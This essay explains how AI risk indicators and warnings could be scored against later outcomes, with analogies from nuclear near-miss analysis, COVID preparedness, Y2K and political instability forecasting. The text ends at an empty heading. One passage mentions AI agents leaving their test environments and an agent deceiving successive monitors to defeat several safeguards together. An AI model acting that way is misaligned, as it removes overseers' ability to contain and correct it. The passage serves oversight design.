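# Checking AI catastrophe risk indicators against what later turned out to be dangerous

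## What AI risk indicators measure and how a warning is scored

An AI risk indicator is a published measure that should rise when the danger from artificial intelligence rises. Business schools, research institutes, campaigning non-profits and AI companies all publish these indicators. Some are clocks or single numbers, some are grades like those used in schools, and others are counts of things that went wrong. Their publishers generally hope that somebody will act on them, for example by delaying a product or passing a law.

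In principle, checking an AI risk indicator means writing down its value on a given date (its *reading*), waiting, having somebody list what then happened (the *outcome record*), and comparing the two. But the publishers warn of different things. One warns of AI that escapes human control, another of the death of a tenth of humanity, and another of a model that can break into well-defended computers. No single list of events would work for all of them, so it helps to begin with what each kind of indicator measures.

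### Five families of indicator

The *AI Safety Clock*, run by the Swiss business school IMD, expresses a judgement about AI danger as minutes to midnight. Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could do humanity significant harm. IMD uses that term for highly capable AI that acts without human oversight, both on screens and in the physical world. Its staff track three qualities of AI systems: sophistication (how well they reason), autonomy (how far they work without people) and execution (how much they can do in the world). They weigh these against regulation, using desk research, expert opinion and a proprietary dashboard of more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. In March 2026 IMD (2026) moved it from 20 minutes to 18, citing among other things four flagship model releases within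 25 days, the spread of AI agents through office software and the Pentagon's push for military AI.

The reading of 18 minutes is hard to test because a minute on this clock does not represent a length of time or a probability. IMD also says it is not trying to predict uncontrolled AGI, and likens such prediction to betting on a lottery that may have no tickets. The clock's movements are easier to check. In March IMD named developments that could move the hand next, such as fully autonomous agents running continuously across organisations with minimal oversight. If those arrived and the hand did not move, IMD would have departed from its own account of the clock. If, over many moves, serious harm was no more common after forward moves than after backward ones, the hand would be tracking something other than danger, perhaps the volume of AI news.

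Expert panels give probabilities with dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert gave a probability of 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2100, those figures rise to 2% and 10%.

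The forecast about the smaller event can be fully checked in 2050, but checking can start sooner because the experts also gave one-in-four odds that the event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough estimate of about 15% by that date. The catastrophe forecasts are harder to check because they are conditional on which of two paths AI progress follows, and the forecast for the path it doesn't follow can never be tested. Scoring also depends on a question's exact wording. The panel gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Institute ruled that this did not count because the models had already been released.

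The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven reviewers read evidence on 37 items in six areas, ranging from risk assessment to governance, and gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each area and then averaged the areas. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

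These grades mostly measure companies' practices, though one area covers results, such as safety benchmark scores and major incidents. The Institute relies mainly on public documents, cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and concedes that poor disclosure is difficult to tell apart from poor safety. The grades would look wrong if, over several years, the lowest-graded companies caused no more serious harm than the highest-graded ones. But the highest-graded companies also build some of the most capable and most widely used systems, so they could have the most incidents even if they took the most precautions. A fair test would compare companies at similar levels of capability and use, but there are only nine companies, so few such comparisons are possible.

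Incident counts involve no forecast. The AI Incident Database collects "harms or near harms realised in the real world" through the deployment of AI, according to its definition as quoted by Shadow AI Watch. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor with a broader automated pipeline, which recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, according to AI News. That is more than the database found in all of 2025. Both figures could be correct, because the two projects collect incidents by different methods, so the size of either count means little on its own.

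An incident count is wrong if somebody later finds many incidents it missed, but it can fail as an indicator of catastrophe even when every entry is correct. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* links the rise in reported incidents to wider real-world use of AI systems, and a count that grows with use could rise for years while each use became safer. Strong evidence of that failure would be several years in which the total and the number of severe cases moved independently. Checking for this requires saving the figures on the day they appear, because the database's totals keep changing, including those for past years, according to a note to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

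Finally, some AI companies test their own models and commit in advance to act if the results cross a threshold. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's threshold is the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. It tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and monitored all the model's agentic uses. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. In expert-led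 tests, the model had turned unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system into working attacks.

The measurement behind such a decision is wrong if outside testers with the same access cannot get the model to do what the threshold describes, or if a model rated below the threshold turns out to have belonged above it. The threshold itself may also be in the wrong place, which would show if serious harm came mainly from models below it, or if models above it did no more harm than the rest. The August wording, "cannot rule out", expresses the company's uncertainty, so no later finding about Astra could have contradicted it. Checking it would take a series of such announcements and a count of how many of the models really were over the threshold.

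### Level, ranking, change and probability

The differences between these families matter less for scoring than the kind of claim that each publisher makes.

"Risk is high" is a claim about a *level*, and it can't be scored on its own because nobody has said where "high" begins. Audrey Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, as saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Very little that might happen by 2030 would contradict "could". A claim about a level becomes testable when somebody specifies beforehand a cut-off, a kind of event, and a period within which the event should follow. OpenAI's threshold has a cut-off but no period. The IMD clock also has no period, and its only cut-off is midnight.

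"A is riskier than B" is a *ranking*. The company grades are largely rankings, although the reviewers also grade against absolute standards, so a C+ is also a level. One way to score a ranking is to take every pair of companies in which one later caused serious harm and the other did not, and count how often the harmful company had the worse grade. This score doesn't measure how much danger there was, because the order could be right whether all the companies were fairly safe or none were.

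"Risk has risen" is a claim about change, like the clock's move from 20 minutes to 18. A scorer can check whether harm then moved in the same direction, and whether the indicator got the direction right more often than a crude rule such as "the trend continues". This requires the measure to stay the same between readings, and often it does not. OpenAI's grade from the Future of Life Institute fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, but the institute had also added two items, on major incidents and on military use, and a new reviewer had joined. Repeating the same question gives a cleaner comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how LEAP asked its panellists again in 2026 about AI's impact on society by 2040, a question from its first round in 2025.

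Even asking the same question repeatedly can mislead if the answer is a probability with a fixed end date. That probability should normally fall as the date approaches and nothing happens, so a forecaster who says "10% by 2030" in both 2026 and 2029 has in effect become much more worried.

"10% by 2030" is a *probability*, and it is the easiest of these claims to score because it includes the event and the deadline. The result of one such forecast is little evidence of its accuracy, since a 10% chance is compatible with either outcome. A hundred forecasts of 10% can be tested, because about ten of them should come true. Tang also reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the odds of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. This is firmer than "could", but 11% and 90% would both fit it, and if the event happened, no one would be alive to score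 the forecast.

Not every percentage is a probability. LEAP's first report gave a figure of 23% for a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. This was the panellists' estimate of the share of the panel that would later choose that scenario as the best match to events. In a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a reader notes that the Institute changed the report's wording after criticism on this point.

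### Scoring a warning: an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an institute publishes, for each of ten new AI models, the probability that the model will contribute to serious harm within a year of release. It flags any model at 50% or more. A year later, a separate group compiles the outcome record and finds that two of the models, A and D, contributed to serious harm.

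| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 70% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Flagged | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Serious harm followed | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Sorting the models by flag and by outcome gives the two-by-two table on which most scoring of warnings rests.

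| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 hit (A) | 2 false alarms (B, C) |
| Not flagged | 1 miss (D) | 6 correctly left alone (E to J) |

The *hit rate* is the share of dangerous cases that the indicator flagged beforehand, here one of two, or 50%. A *false alarm* is a flagged case that did not turn out to be dangerous. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that did, here one of three, or 33%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that turned out to be dangerous, here two of ten, or 20%. A flagged model was therefore more likely to do harm than a model picked at random, which is some evidence that the flags help predict harm.

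The share of correct calls is a poor way to judge the institute, because when dangerous models are rare, never flagging a model is nearly always correct. The institute got seven of the ten models right. Flagging none of them would have got eight right but missed both dangerous ones.

Precision also falls when dangerous cases are rare. A much better indicator might flag 90% of dangerous cases and only 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 cases with a base rate of 20%, it would produce 180 hits and 80 false alarms, for a precision of 69%. With only one dangerous case in 1,000, the same indicator, with unchanged error rates, would produce about 100 false alarms and at best one hit, so precision would fall below 1%. Whether such a warning is worth heeding depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a miss.

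Hit rate and precision both depend on the cut-off the institute uses to flag a model. At 70% it would flag only model A, for a precision of 100% and a hit rate of 50%. At 20% it would flag six models, for a precision of 33% and a hit rate of 100%. The *AUC* ("area under the curve") does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case ranked above a randomly chosen safe one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Two dangerous models and eight safe ones make 16 pairs. Model A ranks above all eight safe models, and D ranks above all but B and C, so the dangerous model ranks higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, for an AUC of 0.875.

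AUC measures only how well the probabilities rank the models. If the institute divided all ten probabilities by ten, its AUC would stay at 0.875, but it would be badly understating the danger. Checking *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, would reveal this. The ten original probabilities add up to 2.9, so the institute in effect expected about three harmful models, and there were two. Ten cases are far too few to tell whether the institute tends to overstate the danger or the gap is due to chance.

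The *Brier score* depends on both order and calibration. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Model A has a squared gap of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and Model D, the miss, has one of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. The average over all ten models is 0.131.

We can judge a score of 0.131 by comparing it with a *baseline forecast*, a simple rule that an indicator must beat to be worth having. Stating 20% for every model, without studying any of them, gives a Brier score of 0.16, so the institute did about 18% better. But nobody knew the 20% rate in advance, so a fairer baseline would use the rate from earlier years. If that had been 10%, the baseline would have scored 0.17.

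*Lead time* is the interval between the warning and the event. If the institute flagged model A in January and the harm came in September, the lead time was eight months. A longer lead time is better only up to a point, because a flag that is never withdrawn will have a long lead time for whatever eventually happens but gives nobody a reason to act this year rather than next. This is why the example includes a one-year limit.

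### When the event has not happened

No AI catastrophe has occurred, and most of these measures are uninformative when the outcome record contains no events. The hit rate is undefined because it becomes zero divided by zero. Precision is zero because every flag is a false alarm. AUC is also undefined because it compares cases where the event occurred with cases where it didn't, and there are no cases of the first kind. The Brier score can still be calculated, but a forecaster who answered 0% every time would get the best possible score.

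Small probabilities make forecasts harder to score. Suppose the two LEAP medians for a catastrophe by 2030, 0.08% and 1%, came from two forecasters who disagreed about the same world. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the lower forecaster will have given that outcome a 99.92% chance and the higher one 99%, so the evidence favours the lower forecaster by a factor of only 1.009. Yet the higher forecaster thought the danger more than twelve times as great, and a government might reasonably plan very differently depending on which of them it believed.

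In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find the same gap in forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Its arrival is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Forecasters could instead be scored on smaller, nearer events. But they caution that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions, such as whether a model will pass 90% on a benchmark by a certain year, may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. This seems right, but such scores are still useful. Doing well on the short-term questions is a necessary test, though not obviously a sufficient one, and a forecaster who does badly on them loses one of the few available grounds for trust.

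Even if catastrophes were common, warnings would be hard to score because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, forecasts help to shape what they predict. Their example is Moore's law, an observation about computer chips that the industry turned into a target and then met. A warning of danger should instead help to prevent what it predicts. In the invented example, model B's developer might have seen the 60%, delayed the release and repaired a flaw that would otherwise have led to serious harm. The outcome record would then show no harm, and B would count as a false alarm. The institute's precision would be one third, lower than if its warning had been ignored, although two thirds would be closer to the truth.

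If Astra never contributes to a serious attack, OpenAI may have overestimated the danger, or the controls may have worked. The absence of an attack isn't enough to show which. A scorer would have to look for evidence that a successful response leaves behind, such as a repaired flaw, a blocked attempt, or an exploit that outside testers could reproduce under controlled conditions. Someone then has to decide which of these count as danger, preferably before seeing which indicators would score well as a result.

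## Deciding afterwards what was dangerous

In the invented example, model B counted as a false alarm. Suppose its developer had blocked a cyberattack by criminals using B, and outside testers later got B to break into a well-defended network. If the scorer counts either event as danger, the institute's precision rises from one third to two thirds and its hit rate from 50% to 67%, although its forecasts haven't changed.

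A scorer can build an outcome record from four kinds of evidence. The first is realised harm, meaning deaths, injuries and losses that have already happened. The second is a *precursor*, or near miss, which is a smaller event that shares part of the causal path to a catastrophe, like the blocked cyberattack. The third is later technical findings, meaning test results that show what a system could have done. The fourth is a retrospective verdict from a panel of experts. Researchers who tested genocide forecasts faced a similar choice and scored the forecasts against three different outcome records.

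### Realised harm and the Global Health Security Index

Realised harm is the most solid of these records because few people dispute a death. But it understates danger whenever luck or a precaution prevented harm, and there may be no catastrophes to record. Even when harm is plentiful, somebody has to count it, and how well they count it may depend on what the indicator measures.

This happened with the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5. A high score means good preparation, so if the index is useful, countries with higher scores should have fewer deaths in an epidemic such as COVID-19, which emerged within months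 of publication.

In an early comparison, Haider and colleagues (2020) found a correlation of 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the scores and reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020. Countries rated as better prepared tended to report somewhat more deaths. After the researchers adjusted for the share of people aged 65 and over, the index had almost no predictive value.

In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, Ledesma and colleagues (2023) replaced reported deaths with excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would have been expected without the pandemic. They then divided each country's figure by the number of deaths expected given the ages of its population. With national income held constant, higher index scores now went with lower mortality (regression coefficient −0.21, 95% confidence interval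 −0.35 to −0.08). This coefficient and the earlier correlation are on different scales, so only their signs can be compared.

Both changes correct an error whose direction is known. A country with few tests and poor death registration reports few COVID-19 deaths, and it also scores badly on an index that rewards the ability to detect disease. Reported deaths therefore made badly prepared countries look safe. Age biased the comparison in the same direction, because COVID-19 kills old people far more often than young ones, and high-scoring countries tend to be rich and have older populations.

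This result probably overturns the finding that the index pointed the wrong way, but it does not settle whether the index predicted well. Many countries lack complete death registers, so their excess mortality has to be estimated with a statistical model. The result held with estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but Ledesma and colleagues could not reproduce it with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Some of the team had also helped to build the index, and the team chose its adjustments after the earlier results were known.

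AI incident counts can lead to the same mistake. A company that closely monitors how people use its models will find more misuse than one that doesn't. If it also publishes what it finds, a scorer who relies on published incidents will rate the more careful company as more dangerous.

### Near misses

Precursors are more common than catastrophes, so a scorer can learn from them sooner, but they are also easier to leave out. For years the US military counted no more than 32 serious accidents with its nuclear weapons. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of such accidents, argues that this list contains errors and lacks key events. An organisation that runs a dangerous system knows most about its near misses and has the strongest reason not to list them. Outsiders who catalogue AI incidents have mostly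 had to work without information from the operators. In *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, Shrishak (2023) notes that existing catalogues rely on media reports, and proposes aviation as a model. Journalists mainly report harm, so a failure caught in time is unlikely to reach such a catalogue.

People who know about a near miss may still draw the wrong lesson from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In one version the manager's mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it escaped failure partly by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They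 felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A panel asked how worried it feels may therefore report less worry after a near miss, even if a panel asked for a probability would not lower its estimate.

How people respond to a near miss also depends on whether it left vivid signs of harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told some participants about an earlier hurricane threat that had come to nothing. These participants were less likely to protect themselves against the next hurricane than participants who had heard nothing about earlier storms or participants whose near miss had left vivid signs of harm. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, attribute the difference to whether people see the near miss as a disaster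 that did not happen or one that almost did. However, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that near-losses did not change individuals' own evaluations, though they did change supply and demand in an experimental insurance market, where people had to guess what others would do.

### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, scores each near miss at a nuclear power plant by the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged. Avoiding damage by luck does not improve the score.

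Plant operators must by law report certain failures and shutdowns to the Commission, whose staff pick out the events that might have mattered. Analysts then use a computer model of the plant that includes the things that can start an accident, the safety systems that should stop it, the combinations of failures that end in core damage, and a probability for each failure. They enter what happened, marking whatever broke as broken but leaving the equipment that worked at its usual probability of failing. The model then calculates the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that an event like this one would have ended in core damage.

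Analysts who look only at what happened can miss the danger in an event where the equipment worked, as an example with invented numbers shows. A storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid while one of its two backup generators is under repair. The other generator starts, and nothing further happens. The analysts mark the grid as lost and the generator under repair as failed. They give the other generator its normal 5% chance of failing to start, even though it did start. If it had failed, the crew would have had a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. The conditional probability of core damage is therefore 0.05 × 0.10, or one in 200. With both generators available and failing independently, it would have been 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10, or one in 4,000, so the repair made the storm twenty times as dangerous.

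The Commission calls an event a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid and left only a thin inner lining. Nobody was hurt, but the programme estimated that the corrosion had raised the probability of core damage by about six in 1,000.

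The method is only as accurate as its plant model. If the model omits a route to core damage, an event on that route will get too low a score. So an indicator that matches a long series of these scores has been checked only against other estimates, though ones that start from real failures.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) compares how aviation, health care and nuclear power collect and assess precursors. Precursor analysis for AI would need four things, starting with an endpoint. In nuclear power, core damage is a useful endpoint because it can happen without mass casualties, as it did when the core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979. The Commission can count such damage without predicting how many people a release of radiation would kill. For AI, the endpoint might be an agent that runs outside its developer's control for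 more than a day, or an attacker who obtains a working method for disabling a power grid.

It would also need compulsory reports from developers and a map of the safeguards between each kind of event and the endpoint. For the 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments, an analyst would list the safeguards that still had to fail, such as the developer's monitoring, the defences of the outside systems and the staff's ability to shut the agent down.

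The analyst's hardest task would be estimating each safeguard's probability of failure. Nuclear regulators have decades of records on pumps and generators, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Developers could estimate some of the probabilities by staging attacks on their own safeguards. But multiplying those probabilities, as in the storm example, would be dangerous because the failures may not be independent. Suppose that three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If whatever defeats the first also defeats the others, they all fail together one time in ten. Unlike a faulty generator, a capable agent can look for ways to defeat several safeguards, and one that has deceived one monitor may well deceive the next by the same method. Nuclear analysts do allow for shared causes of failure, but for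 AI these causes could largely determine the combined probability, and nobody has the data to estimate their effect.

Until such data exist, a coarser record would better reflect what is known. For each event, it could list which safeguards failed, which held and which were not tested, without combining them into a single probability.

### Later technical findings

Tests can show that a system was dangerous even if nothing went wrong. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra met the company's Critical threshold is an example. But OpenAI had also issued the warning, so a finding by outside testers would carry more weight.

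If an indicator flags a model, testers will probably test that model more, and more testing will turn up more dangerous abilities. If they test only flagged models, every dangerous model they find will be one the indicator flagged, so the indicator's hit rate will be 100% however many dangerous models it missed. Testers can correct for this by giving a random sample of unflagged models the same tests, with the same time and money.

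Timing causes another difficulty, because people learn to get more out of an AI model after its release by giving it better tools or instructions. A test in 2028 may therefore show an ability that nobody could have drawn from the model in 2026. Such a result would prove a reassuring forecast from 2026 wrong if the forecast covered everything users might ever do with the model. If the forecast covered only the following year, the test should use methods that were available in that year. An ability also doesn't always lead to harm, since a model may be able to design a weapon that nobody with access to the model wants to build.

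### What a panel knows too late

A panel can weigh all of this evidence together and consider things that no list includes. But its members will usually know what happened, and many experiments suggest that they cannot ignore this knowledge.

The classic work is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of little-known events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one outcome as true, a different one for each group, so most of these students read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

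Students who weren't told the ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. This was the largest shift, but in all 24 comparisons, across four events, people rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who weren't told the ending rated its relevance at 4.28, and those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.78.

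Fischhoff next told 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened. They still gave the reported outcomes probabilities 9.2 points higher than the group that did not know. Another 94 students had to guess how students who had not heard the outcome had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes an earlier study in which students estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked again later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. This is another reason to score only readings saved at the time.

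Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear effect among 890 people in a version of the second experiment, but two lesser-known attempts, in 2024 and 2025, failed. Kamin and Rachlinski, who ran their own experiment on the subject, cite other studies that found the effect in surgeons, other doctors and voters.

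The experiment in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) comes closest to the task of a panel on AI. In it, 76 Stanford students considered whether a city should hire an operator to watch a drawbridge in winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would cost $1 million, so the students were to favour hiring one if the yearly chance of such a flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood. The others heard nearly the same evidence at a trial after a flood, and were told to judge by what the city could have known beforehand.

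At the planning meeting, 6 of 25 students (24%) would have hired the operator. After the flood, 29 of 51 (57%) said the city should have hired the operator. About half of the second group had heard the judge warn about hindsight and ask them to think of other ways events could have turned out. The warning made no difference: 56% of those who heard it held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not.

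The gap shows that at least one group judged badly, but not necessarily which. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. A flood is also evidence about how likely floods were. Suppose someone thought the yearly chance of a flood was equally likely to be 4% or 14%. The average is 9%, just too low to justify hiring the operator. After a flood in the first winter, the 14% figure becomes three and a half times as likely as the 4% figure, and the average rises to about 12%. This person can now reasonably say both that the bridge was more dangerous than it had seemed and that the city was right not to hire anybody. The law article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts have no consistent way of deciding when an outcome is evidence about the earlier probability or about the quality of a decision.

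A panel on AI should therefore judge how dangerous a system was separately from whether a warning was reasonable at the time. It may use the outcome to judge the danger, but not the warning.

Judging a warning without regard to the outcome is hard, even when the probabilities are known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions to 20 students and stated the risks. In one case, a surgeon's patient faced an 8% chance of dying in an operation that would relieve pain and extend life. The students rated the decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher after a success. Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that outcomes should not affect such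 ratings, but their ratings showed the effect too.

In a later experiment by Baron and Hershey, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his thinking at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The medical experiment had only twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and also found that outcomes affected the ratings.

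These biases would pull a panel's verdicts towards the record of realised harm, because dangers would seem obvious if harm followed and warnings would seem foolish if it did not. The panel would then add little to a list of harms, when its purpose is to catch dangers the list leaves out. Since instructions did so little in the drawbridge experiment, it seems better not to tell the panel the outcome at all. Its members could receive only documents from before a certain date, covering some cases that ended badly and some that did not. They should not see the indicator's reading either, or they may simply agree with it. Hiding the outcome is impossible in famous cases because everybody knows it, so the panel would have to record its view of each new system before the outcome is clear.

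### Warnings that people heeded

The repair of computer software before the year 2000 is the best-known case of a warning that people acted on, and it is hard to classify in any record of outcomes. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read "00" as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, about $100 billion in the United States alone by the Commerce Department's estimate, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

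A scorer who counts only harm would call this a false alarm. Sceptics have a stronger argument than the lack of disaster. Some countries and many small firms had done little to prepare and also had few problems, though they should have suffered if the danger had been as great as the warnings suggested. But the comparison is not clean, because many of them depended less on computers, and they could use software that its makers had already repaired for everyone. They could also fix faults after the date, once others had shown how.

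Individual systems give firmer evidence. Engineers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program and see whether it failed, and often it did. Some faults escaped repair. In Sheffield, England, a laboratory program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women because of the date change, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome. So the faults were real and could hurt people. Neither kind of evidence shows whether thousands of faults at once would have brought down banks or power grids, which was the more alarming claim, or whether half the money would have achieved the same result. A fair scorer would count the warnings about faulty programs as correct and leave the warnings of general collapse unscored.

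An AI developer can run the same kind of test. If it repairs a model after a warning, it can keep the unrepaired version and let outside testers try the predicted misuse on both, under controlled conditions. If only the unrepaired version can do the damage, the warning was right about the flaw. If neither can, the repair does not explain the absence of harm. The scorer should set this rule before seeing the results, and should give credit only where somebody documented the response at the time. Otherwise the publisher of an indicator could claim that every false alarm was a disaster someone prevented.

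Publishers may also worry that the public will trust them less if people heed a warning and nothing happens. Evidence from hurricanes is mildly encouraging. PreventionWeb describes a study of people in South Carolina who evacuated before Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. The researchers found no "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. The unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave again.

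## Political instability models tested on past data

Researchers who forecast coups and civil wars have many past cases to test their forecasts against. Serious political instability breaks out somewhere in the world two or three times a year, and scholars have recorded the outbreaks since the 1950s. Forecasters can therefore *back-test* a warning system by applying it to past data as if the later years were unknown, and then checking its warnings against what happened in those years.

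The Political Instability Task Force, a group of mostly academic researchers with CIA funding, built one such system. Its model did extremely well on one decade and poorly on the next, which makes it a useful case for judging how far to trust a good back-test.

### How the Task Force built its model

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counts civil wars, "adverse regime changes", and genocides or mass killings of political opponents as instability. Civil wars qualify if they kill at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. Adverse regime changes are mostly sudden shifts from democracy towards authoritarian rule, but they also include the collapse of a central government. The researchers merged events in the same country into one episode if they overlapped or followed one another within five years. They found 141 episodes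 between 1955 and 2003, in about 7,500 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), so new instability began in only 1.9% of country-years.

Because these events are so rare, the team used a method that medical researchers use to study uncommon diseases. It matched each outbreak, or *onset*, with three randomly chosen countries in the same region that had stayed stable. If a country in sub-Saharan Africa became unstable in 1969, for example, the team picked three others there that were stable from 1965 to 1971. It then compared all four as they were in 1967, two years before the onset. Because the countries shared a region and a year, differences in region or year could not explain why only one became unstable. The team had enough data for 117 onsets and 351 stable controls, and it drew the controls three times to check that the results did not depend on the draw.

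The team tried many variables and kept four. The table shows how much each one multiplies the odds of an onset (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not).

| Variable | Comparison | Odds multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of regime | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 37 | 13.5 to 101 |
| Conflict nearby | Major armed conflict in four or more bordering states, against fewer | 22 | 3.4 to 142 |
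| Infant mortality | High (75th percentile), against low (25th percentile) | 6.6 | 2.9 to 15 |
| State-led discrimination | Severe discrimination against at least one minority, against none or less | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.5 |

Regime type has five categories, and the table shows only the most dangerous one. "Factionalism" means polarised competition between blocs that pursue narrow interests and refuse to compromise. Full autocracies had the lowest odds of instability, although full democracies did not differ from them significantly. Infant mortality can be useful in a forecast even if it does not cause coups. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, suggest that it is a proxy for how well a country meets people's basic needs.

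On the matched samples, the model classified about 80% of the onsets and 80% of the controls correctly. Among the tenth of cases with the highest estimated risk, 87% were followed by an onset two years later. That 87% overstates how well the model would do in practice, because one case in four in the sample was an onset by design, compared with fewer than one in fifty in the real world. The matching also left out countries that became unstable soon after the year under comparison, which are probably the hardest to tell apart from the real onsets.

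### Statistical significance as a guide to prediction

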